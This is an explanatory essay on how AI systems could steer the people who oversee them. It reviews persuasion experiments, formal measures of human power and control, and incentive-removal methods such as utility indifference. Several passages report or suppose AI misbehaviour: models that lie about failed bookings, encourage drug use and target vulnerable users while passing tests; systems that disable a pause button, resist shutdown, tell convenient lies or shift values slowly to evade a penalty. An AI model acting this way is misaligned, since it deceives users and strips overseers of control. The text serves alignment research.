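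Only 22 percent of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias. A "Sponsored" label and an explicit warning lowered the share of sponsored choices to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose, the share fell to 40.7 percent, and only 15 percent of people reported bias. Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more eager to do so than the rest. They may have come to want the book, or most of the books may have been about equally good for them, so that their choice mattered little, unlike an overseer's decision on a ten-year contract.

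### Changing what the overseer wants

An AI system can also shape preferences, and nobody has to intend this for training to encourage it. Many systems learn from a numerical reward, such as the minutes people spend watching videos. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. In a causal graph, an incentive to influence a person appears as a path that runs through them:

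system's action → person's state → later reward

The length of time over which the system counts its rewards matters a great deal. Suppose a viewer likes cookery videos and watches them for 10 minutes a day. At first, the same viewer would watch angry political clips for only 6 minutes a day. After ten days of these clips, the viewer's taste has changed, and they watch the clips for 15 minutes a day from then on.

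| Days counted | Cookery throughout | Political clips throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 18 | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 30 | 300 minutes | 360 minutes |

A system that maximises watching time over a week will show cookery programmes to a viewer who likes them. If it maximises watching time over a month, it will change the viewer's tastes, because the viewer will watch more once they have changed. The reward formula is the same in both cases and doesn't mention tastes. The viewer can switch off at any moment, and each day they watch what they like by then.

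Similarly, if training rewards a system for the number of plans its overseer approves over a year, the system does better if the overseer comes to like the kind of plan it can produce most easily. Carroll and colleagues point out that an incentive to change people does not guarantee that a system will do so. The system may have too little data to learn that people can change, or too little influence to change them easily.

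In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how training on approval changes a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, and these users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

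The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In conversations modelled on therapy, it encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted to hear that such things were fine. When a booking tool failed and users could not see the failure, the model told them that the booking had gone through. In a third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and would rate the conversation better if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and more users went ahead. In all these cases the users' input had its full effect, since their ratings determined how the model changed, and the model learned how to get good ratings.

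Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users responsive to this treatment. The model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An average over all users can therefore look harmless while a system steers the few people it can. If the overseer is one of them, a harmless average doesn't show that the overseer is still in control.

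Attempts to fix this had mixed results. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter removed the behaviour it could detect, but training still rewarded the model for avoiding bad ratings.

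The experiment only partly supports the account of changing preferences. Users in the therapy conversations already wanted approval for what they planned to do, so the model exploited an existing desire rather than creating one. Longer horizons matter in the video example, but Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful behaviour when they trained over as many as ten steps of conversation, compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to change the result, but their experiment doesn't show that. Simulated users may also be easier to please than real ones, and the researchers call the smoking scenario unrealistic.

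### How far conversation moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model instructed to persuade them. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A typical version of the chatbot moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. A chatbot with every feature that increased persuasion would have moved them an estimated 15.9 points.

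Tailoring arguments to the individual, one of the feared techniques, added less than half a point on average. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, and chatbots tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Many of those claims were wrong. With these instructions, only 62 percent of the claims made by the most persuasive version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. Yet the errors do not seem to explain the persuasion, since one model told to make up information said more false things but was no more persuasive. As in the prosecutor's case, a system can steer decisions by choosing which truths to present, so a ban on lying would leave much of its influence intact.

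A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters were offered cash prizes, chose the issues, and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

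The AI systems' advantage came from speed and volume. They wrote replies of almost 300 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Such a limit would be easy to state in a specification, because it concerns only the messages. But the coached debaters still moved people nearly 10 points, so an AI system under this limit would still have considerable influence.

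Five to ten months later, the shift caused by the AI systems had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about slow changes in what people believe or value, at least after isolated conversations. It is less reassuring about single decisions, because the hospital is bound by a ten-year contract even if the overseer changes their mind a month after signing.

Changing an opinion is also different from changing an action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found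 no correlation between the two effects. They could have missed a moderate correlation, since they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other. The results still make it risky to use opinion ratings to predict how often a system could get an overseer to press "approve".

Many of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. The conversation got them to act on their view rather than overriding it. If an AI system obtained an overseer's approval by reminding them of something they care about, the log would look the same as if it had worn them down.

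The people in these studies were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about something they had no responsibility for. An overseer may know the subject well, have colleagues to consult and expect to answer for mistakes, which should make them harder to steer. Other differences favour the AI system, which may work with the same overseer every day and supply most of what they know about its plans. The experiments with real people also used systems that researchers had told to persuade or had trained to steer, so they measure a system's ability to steer people, not whether it would do so unprompted. Williams and colleagues did see steering emerge without instructions, but in a system trained on simulated users' ratings. None of these experiments put a real person in charge of stopping a system that stood to gain from carrying on.

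Even a weak influence could be enough if the system can choose when to ask for approval. Suppose an overseer would approve a bad plan 10 percent of the time, through haste or inattention, and steering raises this to 20 percent. If the system can submit the plan ten times and each decision is independent, steering raises the chance of at least one approval from 65 to 89 percent.

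## Measuring control from the overseer's goals

Turner's red-shoes test checks whether people's choices still depend on what they want. Other researchers have quantified the same idea. By their definitions, an overseer has control if outcomes vary with the overseer's goals because of what the overseer does. The second condition, that the overseer's actions cause the variation, matters because a machine could work out what people want and provide it while ignoring everything they tell it.

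### Queen Alice's dinner

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AI systems whose single overriding aim is to keep the people in charge able to guide and correct them. A system with this aim needs some measure of how much power those people have. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published such a measure in 2024.

Harms's model has four variables: a person's values, their action, the outcome, and an environment that contains everything else, including the AI system. Values affect the action, and the action affects the outcome. Values can also affect the outcome directly, for example if someone reads a person's wishes from their face. The environment can affect all three.

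Write x for the environment, v for the person's values and v(d) for how good outcome d is by those values. Write v′ for a second set of values, drawn at random from a fixed distribution Q. The person's local power is

localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

Outcome d follows when the person acts on their own values v, and outcome d′ follows when they act on the random values v′. In both cases the rest of the world responds as if the person's values were v′, so the two terms differ only in the person's action. Local power is therefore how much the person gains, measured by v, from acting on v rather than v′.

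Harms's example is a queen called Alice, who orders dinner from her servants. On a scale from −100 to 100, pizza is worth 80 to her, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite 90 percent of the time and each of the other foods 5 percent of the time. The servants bring what she ordered 70 percent of the time and each of the other foods 15 percent of the time. Alice then gets pizza on 64.5 percent of evenings and each of the others on 17.75 percent, so her dinner is worth on average

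0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5.

If she ordered by random values, each food would arrive equally often, and the average would be (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or about 13.3. Her local power is the difference, about 31.

| What the servants do | Worth of dinner if she orders by her own values | Worth if she orders by random values | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey 70 percent of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31 |
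| Always obey | 70 | 13.3 | 57 |
| Read her mind and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Make her order pizza, then obey | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The mind-reading servants always bring Alice her favourite food, but she has no power because, in both terms, they read the random values v′ and serve whatever those values favour, regardless of what she orders. In real life, Alice would get the food she wants until the servants misread her, and then she could not correct the mistake.

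In the last row, the servants manipulate Alice into ordering pizza no matter what she wants, and then obey her. They pass the causal test, because a different order would have brought a different dinner. But her order no longer depends on her values, so the two terms are equal and her power is zero, even though she happens to like pizza.

Local power describes one person with one set of values. For power in general, Harms averages over the values the person might have had:

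power(x) = E[localPower(x, v)], with v drawn from Q.

In the dinner example, Q gives each food a random whole number from −100 to 100. Alice's power is then about 23 with the unreliable servants, 43 with the obedient ones and still 0 in the last two rows. An AI system's policy π gets credit for the power it adds compared with π₀, the policy of doing nothing:

gain(π) = E[power(x) given π] − E[power(x) given π₀].

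Harms calls this gain "empowerment", but it is a different quantity from the one in bits that Klyubin and colleagues defined.

The measure also works for the settled overseer, for whom counting actual decisions failed. Suppose that in the approve-or-stop example an outcome is worth 1 to an overseer who wants it and −1 to one who does not. With the plain message, an overseer who acts on their own values gets 1, and one who acts on random values gets 0 on average, so power is 1. It is still 1 if everyone knows in advance what the overseer wants, because Q is fixed and does not depend on what anyone knows. With the irresistible message, power is 0. If the system gives all overseers the opposite of what they want, power is −1, whereas a measure of information would give the maximum score.

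Harms also applied the measure to the 2015 shutdown button problem. Suppose an AI system knows that its overseer almost certainly wants it to shut down. If it maximises the overseer's power, it waits for the command and obeys rather than shutting down immediately, because once shut down it could not respond to any other order. The result is less reassuring when the overseer acts many times and the system's objective counts their power at every step. Shutting down early would deprive the overseer of a capable and obedient machine at every later step, which may be reason enough for the system to refuse to shut down.

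### What the formula overlooks

Harms's measure does not detect manipulation through the shortlist of suppliers. From suppliers A, B and C, the overseer picks A, worth 90. Someone with random values would pick each of the three equally often and get 80 on average, so local power is 10. From D, E and F, the overseer picks D, worth 60, against an average of 50, so local power is again 10. The second list leaves the overseer 30 points worse off, but local power is the same because the formula subtracts what a random choice from the same list would bring. The full list of six would give 25, so the measure does favour longer lists, but it does not penalise a short list for leaving out the overseer's favourites.

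Replacing someone's values also doesn't change their power, because power is an average over values drawn from Q and doesn't depend on the values the person actually has. If the servants could make Alice love broccoli, her power would stay the same.

Changing Alice's preferences could even raise her power. Suppose a course of lessons would cure her slips of the tongue, so that she always ordered her favourite food, but would also make her prefer broccoli to everything else. Her power would rise from about 43 to 50, and servants who maximised it would enrol her. Harms recognised from the start that a system that maximises only power will reshape people's values completely if that makes them more powerful, so he added a separate penalty for changing values.

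Harms avoided the apparent fix of using people's actual values in the average because it would assign no power to someone whose values were predictable. If Q were the real distribution of Alice's values, and everyone knew that she loved pizza, then v′ would always equal v, the two terms would cancel, and her measured power would be zero. Her servants could then increase it by making her tastes unpredictable. A fixed Q removes this reason to tamper with her values, but it also prevents the formula from registering any tampering.

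### The retraction

In 2025 Harms withdrew the formula, having found that it rewards an AI system for ruining the world. The argument takes only a few lines. Assume that an action reveals exactly which values produced it, and that the AI system can bring about any outcome it likes. Its behaviour is then a function f(w, r), where w stands for the values the person has and r for the values their action reveals. Power becomes

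E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))].

In the first term, the person has values v′ but acts on v, so action and values disagree. In the second term they agree. Because of the minus sign, the score goes up when outcomes in the second term are bad. The system can therefore follow this rule:

- if action and values disagree, do what the action asks;
- if they agree, bring about whatever is worst for as many kinds of values as possible.

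If v equals v′, the two terms are identical and cancel, so the ruin never counts against the system. But the people in the calculation who act on values other than their own are mostly hypothetical. Real people mostly act on their own values, and the second part of the rule applies when they do.

Harms had believed the minus sign was harmless. In the second term the system sees only v′, so it cannot aim for outcomes that are bad by the particular values v. But some outcomes are terrible by almost anyone's values, and the system can aim for those.

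Alice's dinner shows how large the error can be. In a version of the example, the kitchen also has poison, worth −100 to everybody, and the servants can tell what Alice likes best. They serve poison whenever she orders her favourite, and otherwise bring what she ordered. If she orders by her own values while the servants respond to random ones, her order matches the random favourite a third of the time, and dinner is worth 13.3 on average. If she orders by the random values too, she gets poison nine times in ten, and the average is −88.7. Her local power is therefore 13.3 + 88.7 = 102, compared with 57 when the servants simply obey, even though the real Alice, who wants pizza and usually orders it, is poisoned on nine evenings out of ten.

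Harms considered dropping the subtracted term. The system would then have less reason to do harm, but when an instruction was ambiguous it would tend to do what typical values favour, which might include gathering power for itself until someone clarified the instruction. Harms also considered keeping the term and adding another layer of imaginary values, but was satisfied with neither repair and kept the formula only as a warning.

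The error had gone unnoticed for more than a year, apparently by everyone who read the formula, until Harms found it while working through a toy problem. In the meantime, Potham and Harms had listed five ways of training corrigible models, including reinforcement learning with a formal corrigibility metric as the reward, and had cited Harms's work for the metric. They suggested training agents with simulated overseers and using the successful runs as training data for language models. Harms had warned in 2024 against making such formulas central to training, and the error showed that the warning was well founded. A verifier would not have helped, since it would have correctly certified a high score under the flawed formula.

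### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham measure power without subtracting anything. For them a goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the hospital has a new supplier. A person's capability to attain goal g from state s is

- C(g, s) = 1 if s already belongs to g;
- C(g, s) = 0 if s is a final state outside g;
- C(g, s) = γ × E[C(g, s′)] otherwise, where s′ is the next state.

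The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach. Apart from this discount, C is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they had it. Individual power adds up the capabilities over all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ.

Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, so a choice between two certain results gives 1 bit. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more than chancy ones, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, four goals that each succeed half the time give log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

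They derive this form from axioms, including that power should depend only on how attainable goals are, not on which goals are attainable. The AI system is not given people's goals and does not infer them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version in a small simulated world where a locked door separated a person from most of the rooms. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go.

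Applied to the approve-or-stop example, with "the plan goes ahead" and "the plan stops" as the only goals and no discount for delay, both measures separate the cases that the older tests confused:

| Case | Harms's power | Heitzig and Potham's power |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message, values unknown | 1 | 1 bit |
| Irresistible message | 0 | 0 bits |
| Message chosen by coin toss | 0 | −1 bit |
| Plain message, settled overseer | 1 | 1 bit |

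The second column depends on a model of human behaviour, which gives the probability that a person with a given goal takes each action in a given state. The state includes what the AI system has already done, so the model can represent the effect of a message. For the irresistible message, the model has to predict that an overseer who wants the plan stopped will still approve it. If it instead assumes that people follow their goals whatever they read, both goals look attainable, so the measure gives the overseer the full 1 bit and does no better than the causal test.

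The behaviour model also distinguishes this measure from empowerment, which assumes the person could take any action. Suppose someone picks the right one of two options 88 percent of the time, and does worse as the number of options grows. Their power peaks at about 1.1 bits with six options. With a hundred options, they find the right one only 7 percent of the time and their power falls to −1.05 bits, while their empowerment keeps rising to 6.6 bits. A system that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

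A person's capability also depends on how the system handles their mistakes. If they give the wrong command 10 percent of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1 percent, their capability is about 0.89 when the system obeys immediately. It rises to 0.96 if the system asks for confirmation once, and falls slightly if it asks twice. Maximising empowerment would give the system no reason to ask for confirmation.

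But a system that increases people's power in general may reduce their control over the system itself. In another of the examples by Heitzig and Potham, the AI system can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It will usually disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. In a simulation where its help raised a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, it left the pause button working only if the person's chance of pressing it at any given step was below about one in eleven. An overseer who often wanted to pause the system would be unable to, and the measure would count disabling the button as an increase in their power.

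### False beliefs that raise the score

Both measures penalise many lies. If an AI system tells overseers that a ruinous contract will save money, those who want to save money will sign it and lose money instead. They can't attain their goal, so the score falls. The measures penalise this lie only if the list of goals includes saving money. If the only goals are "the contract is signed" and "the contract is not signed", every overseer still gets the one they aim for, and the score doesn't fall.

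Heitzig and Potham predict that a system maximising their measure might still give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when those beliefs would leave people able to attain more of their goals. They expect this in situations where people who correctly anticipate each other end up with a bad result for everyone.

In a hypothetical case, two neighbours share a footbridge that needs repair. If both help, the bridge stands and each can reach four places. If either stays at home, it collapses and each can reach only two. Each would help if they expected the other to, but each correctly expects the other to stay at home, so each has 1 bit of power. An AI system then falsely tells each of them that the other has promised to come. Both turn up, the bridge stands, and each has 2 bits of power.

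In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham estimate the chance of achieving each goal twice. The first estimate uses what the person believes about others and determines how the person acts. The second uses what the AI system expects others to do and determines the person's power. The person's beliefs therefore affect the score only through the actions they produce, whether or not those beliefs are true.

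Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this is a fault, because such effects occur only when they increase human power overall. The neighbours might agree once they have a sound bridge. But they could also reasonably object that the system now decides what they believe about each other, and that they couldn't tell if it stopped doing so for their benefit. The objection seems stronger, because the overseer's control was supposed to protect people if the system's judgement turned out to be bad, and here the system's own model determines which lies are beneficial.

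If the effect is undesirable, they suggest subtracting a penalty that grows with the distance between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system's model predicts. Besides discouraging lies, this would give the system a reason to share its model with people. However, the penalty covers only beliefs about other people, not, for example, beliefs about a contract. It also misses a lie that comes true. After the system has spoken, each neighbour expects the other to come and the model predicts the same, so there is nothing to penalise. Because the penalty is only one term in a sum, a large enough gain in power would outweigh it.

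The comparison still depends on the model, which may be wrong. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate picture of the world, and they see a particular risk in the model of human behaviour. If a system's model overestimates how hard people are to mislead, the system will give itself a good score for messages that mislead them. Heitzig and Potham ask for independent attempts to break the whole approach before anyone relies on it.

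### Which goals, and whose

Someone also has to write the list of possible goals, and the result can depend heavily on how finely they divide it. Suppose the hospital's contract could start in any of four months. If the list contains a separate goal for each starting month and one for "no contract", an overseer with a free choice has log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. An irresistible message that secures approval but leaves the starting month to the overseer reduces this only to 2 bits. If the list contained only "contract" and "no contract", the same message would reduce the result from 1 bit to 0. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list is open to error and manipulation. They suggest, as one alternative, making every state of the world model a goal, which shifts the decision to whoever chooses the states.

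Their measure, like Harms's, doesn't change when people's wants change. If an AI system persuades every overseer to like the plan, power remains at 1 bit because an overseer who wanted to stop the plan still could. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also hold the person's goal fixed during each stretch of interaction they analyse, so their theorem doesn't cover a system that changes the goal partway through.

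Heitzig and Potham mention the possibility of weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, with the AI system updating the weights as it learns. This would make the measure more useful to a system meant to assist a particular person, but it would bring back the problem that Harms avoided by fixing Q. Suppose only "the plan goes ahead" is attainable, and half of all overseers want it. The weighted sum inside the logarithm is 0.5. If the system gets everyone to want the plan, the sum rises to 1, although nobody can do anything they couldn't do before. The measure can therefore reward the system for changing people's goals. Leaving actual goals out of the measure avoids this, but the measure then doesn't reflect whether the system has changed them.

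Chin and colleagues include both setting goals and achieving them in their description of control, but the measures of Harms and of Heitzig and Potham cover only the ability to achieve them. A system can still shape the overseer's goals, or supply beliefs that happen to raise the score, and the overseer will appear fully in control.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) closes the loophole of changing a person's goals by judging outcomes by the goals they started with. It studies an adviser that influences someone only through messages, and it avoids any distribution over possible goals because the person has one utility function. The adviser's power must be zero if its messages have no effect, and must equal that of an agent acting directly if the person always complies. The person's loss is what they could have attained at the outset minus what they actually attain.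 If Alice's servants made her love broccoli and then served it on request, she could have had a dinner worth 80 by her original values but would be eating one worth −50, a loss of 130.

Calculating this requires knowing Alice's original values, which input-based definitions were meant to make unnecessary. The result also doesn't depend on how her values changed. If she came to prefer broccoli after reading about nutrition and thinking it over for a year, the loss would still be 130.

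## Limiting the AI's influence on the overseer, or its reason to influence

Measures of power leave gaps because an AI system can change an overseer's beliefs and values without lowering the score. A designer could instead try to restrict the influence itself. The strictest rule allows the AI no influence on the overseer's decision. Some looser rules limit how much the AI may change the overseer, compared with how they would have been without it. Others allow any influence as long as the AI gains nothing from it.

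### No influence

Computer security has an exact definition of having no influence. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published it in 1982, with shared computers in mind, where some users handle secrets that other users must not learn. The users with secrets are noninterfering if nothing they do changes what the others see. In symbols, for every sequence of commands w,

output(w) = output(w without the commands of users with secrets),

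where "output" is what the other users see. If the two sides are always equal, no secret can leak, because the others would see the same thing if the users with secrets had never touched the computer.

For human control, the AI takes the place of the users with secrets. Read literally, noninterference would then stop the overseer from seeing any message from the AI. A milder version lets the overseer read messages but requires that they make no difference to the decision:

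H(l, m) = H(l, m′) for all values l and all messages m and m′.

The approve-or-stop example violates this condition because an overseer who does not want the contract stops it after the plain message but approves it after the irresistible one. This is true even if the AI always sends the plain message, since the condition covers every message the AI could send.

The condition removes the arrow from M to H, which also rules out useful advice, and the loss can be large. Suppose one contract in five has a ruinous exit clause that only the AI has noticed. A sound contract gains the hospital €1 million and a ruinous one loses it €3 million. An overseer who approves everything gains an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = €0.2 million per contract. An honest warning would let them stop the ruinous contracts and raise the average to €0.8 million.

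Security engineers often relax such rules by opening a channel for approved information. The hospital could let the AI send only a "yes" or "no" about whether the contract has a ruinous clause. But that one bit is enough to determine the decision to approve or stop. If the overseer relies on the answer, the AI can determine the decision by choosing what to answer. Limiting the amount of information therefore can't prevent steering while still allowing the warning.

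### Penalising changes in values

Harms's measure of power ignores changes in people's values, so he multiplied it by a factor that shrinks when the AI causes them. The score of a policy π is

gain(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

P(V | π) gives the probability of each set of values the person might end up with under the AI's policy, and P(V | π₀) gives the same probabilities for an AI that does nothing. The similarity, sim, is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Harms's example of such a function is e⁻ᴰ, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

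D = Σ p ln(p / p₀).

Here p is the probability of a set of values under the AI's policy, and p₀ is its probability if the AI does nothing.

The lessons that cure Queen Alice's slips of the tongue but make her prefer broccoli would raise her power from 43 to 50. This example assumes that she would have no power over her dinner if the servants did nothing. Without lessons, she prefers pizza with probability 0.9 and broccoli with probability 0.1, and the lessons reverse these figures. The similarity is then about 0.17, so the lessons lower the score from 43 to about 9, and the servants don't enrol her. Gentler lessons might cure her slips while raising the probability of broccoli only to 0.2. Their similarity is about 0.96 and their score about 48, so the servants would enrol her. Harms chose to multiply because he saw no obvious rate at which to exchange power for changes in values, but multiplying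 also sets such a rate.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a related penalty on simulated users of a recommender system, which chooses items such as videos or news to show people. Simulated users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a system that planned ahead could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

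The researchers scored each recommendation against three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed under random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender. An ordinary system maximised only the score for current preferences, while the penalised system maximised the sum of all three.

| Recommendations valued by | Short-sighted system | System that plans ahead | Penalised system that plans ahead |
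|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 percent and kept users much closer to both baselines.

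In practice, designers cannot observe preferences and have to infer them from clicks, so Carroll and colleagues also trained systems on a model of users learned from records of their choices. The penalised system again scored far higher on the sum of the three values, at 15.5 against 3.4 for the unpenalised system. But estimates from the learned model put the unpenalised system's total at 7.2, more than twice the true figure, so an auditor relying on them would have underestimated the damage. The researchers also built the simulation so that a system that planned ahead would act on its incentive to change people, and they expect real users to be more complicated.

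A large enough change in taste can still outweigh a penalty of this kind. The viewer in the earlier example would watch 10 minutes of cookery a day, or 6 minutes of political clips, rising to 15 once the clips have changed their taste. If a random feed would not change their taste, the three values for cookery add up to 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 minutes a day. The clips get 15 + 6 + 6 = 27, so the system sticks with cookery. But if the viewer came to watch 20 minutes of clips a day instead of 15, the clips would score 32, and the system would choose them in the long run.

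### What would have happened without the AI

All such penalties compare people's values with a baseline, and the choice of baseline causes problems. Harms uses the values people would have if the AI did nothing. If an overseer asks to learn about the history of philosophy and the lesson changes their mind about something, their values become less similar to the baseline. The AI therefore has a reason to teach badly or refuse. If it has already taught the lesson, it has a reason to make the overseer unlearn it, to bring their values back to the baseline. Harms pointed out both faults when he proposed the measure.

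The baseline also discourages the AI from protecting people from others. Suppose a supplier's lobbyist is trying to influence the overseer. If the AI does nothing, the probability that the overseer comes to want the contract will rise from 50 to 90 percent. If the AI exposes the lobbyist's false claims, the probability stays at 50 percent, but the similarity to the baseline is only 0.6. If it does nothing, or repeats the false claims itself, the similarity is 1. Harms agreed with readers who raised this objection, and added that the AI could not even give people tools to defend themselves.

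Over a longer period, it becomes hard to say what would happen if an AI did nothing. Its owners would probably switch it off and build another, which might gradually change their values. The original AI would then have a reason to produce those same changes.

Using people's initial values as the baseline avoids speculation about replacements, but it counts all later growth as a fault. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and do not want a system that tries to keep preferences from changing. Ideally, they would compare users with people who had access to all the available content, could take it all in, and were free to shape their own preferences. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers settled for a random feed. A random feed also influences people, and nobody has shown that its influence is harmless.

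Harms's reply was to reset the baseline at each moment, as if the AI had a tiny chance of freezing for any given minute. The baseline is what the overseer would value if the AI froze now, rather than if it had never acted. An AI that has spent months protecting an overseer from lobbyists loses almost nothing by this standard, because one minute's inaction would hardly change what the overseer wants. The problem of the replacement AI also disappears, since nobody could build a new system in a minute.

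Unfortunately, the reset allows slow drift. Suppose an AI raises the probability that the overseer wants the contract from 10 to 90 percent. If it does this in one jump, the similarity is about 0.17. If it does this over 80 days, one percentage point a day, and the baseline resets daily, the similarity stays above 0.999 every day, and the product of all 80 daily similarities is about 0.98. This happens because D grows with the square of the change when changes are small. Splitting a shift into twice as many steps cuts each step's penalty to about a quarter and the total penalty to about half. With enough steps, the AI can change the overseer's values completely and incur almost no penalty.

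The same problem came up in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's essay *The limits of corrigibility*, where a reader asked whether an AI should answer to the user as they were at the start or as they are now. An AI that answers to the original user must ignore what they have since learned, but one that answers to the current user can keep changing the standard by which people judge it. Paul Christiano, whose proposal the essay criticises, chose the current user and accepted that their values can shift. He wanted the AI to change those values only in ways the user wants, which would require it to know how people want their values to develop. The reader replied that people often have only a vague idea of this, which leaves much of the choice to the AI.

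Another of Harms's readers suggested that each instruction permit a certain amount of influence, so that a request for a philosophy lesson would permit about as much as such lessons usually have. Harms found this promising but worried that the AI might stay within that amount and still go against the purpose of the lesson, for example by making a deal with a propagandist who offers resources in exchange for converting the pupil.

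### Removing the incentive to steer

The third approach lets the overseer learn from the AI but changes what the AI gains by influencing them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, defined what designers would have to remove. An AI has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its decision can change its reward by influencing that variable. For an AI that makes a single decision, they proved that a causal graph allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. If the AI's reward R depends on whether the plan goes ahead, the approve-or-stop example contains such a path:

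M → H → S → R

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) explains that the path shows only that the AI may have a reason to control H, whereas the absence of a path would rule out such a reason. Here the AI does have a reason. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 if the plan goes ahead and 0 if it stops. It expects 5 from the plain message, after which half of all overseers approve the plan, and 10 from the irresistible message, after which all of them do.

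Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, removes this difference by giving the AI, when it is stopped, the utility it would have expected from carrying on. In the example, it gets 10 either way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that bases this amount on what the AI expects once it has reached the point where someone could press the button. Such an AI may still have a reason to avoid that point, or to turn itself into a system without a button.

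Carey and Everitt note that even with the right compensating reward, the AI chooses its message as if nobody could ask it to stop, because it maximises E[R | H = 1], its expected reward given approval. It therefore has no reason to keep the stop mechanism working, and it may pass its work to other agents that will not stop.

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to work by Jessica Taylor in 2016, corrects this by making the AI plan for both decisions. It maximises

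E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)],

where Rᴺ is its normal reward and Rˢ is a reward for shutting down properly. Because the formula sets H by intervention, the AI prepares for a stop command but gets no credit for making one less likely.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalised this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world delicate if designers find it hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective counts all effects of the AI's action on its reward except those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, designers give the delicate part the values it would have had under some default action. In the example, H is delicate and the default is the plain message, so the AI evaluates every message as if half of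 all overseers would approve.

The table shows the reward each kind of AI expects from each message. In the last column, the irresistible message also raises the plan's reward from 10 to 11 if the plan goes ahead, for a reason unrelated to the overseer. For example, the same presentation might get better terms from the supplier.

| Objective | Plain message | Irresistible message | Irresistible message with extra benefit |
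|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Causal indifference | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Path-specific objective | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |

All the objectives except ordinary reward make the AI plan as if the arrow from M to H were missing. The causal test deletes the same arrow, but these objectives delete it from the AI's planning, so the AI cannot gain by steering the overseer. The message still affects the overseer in the real world.

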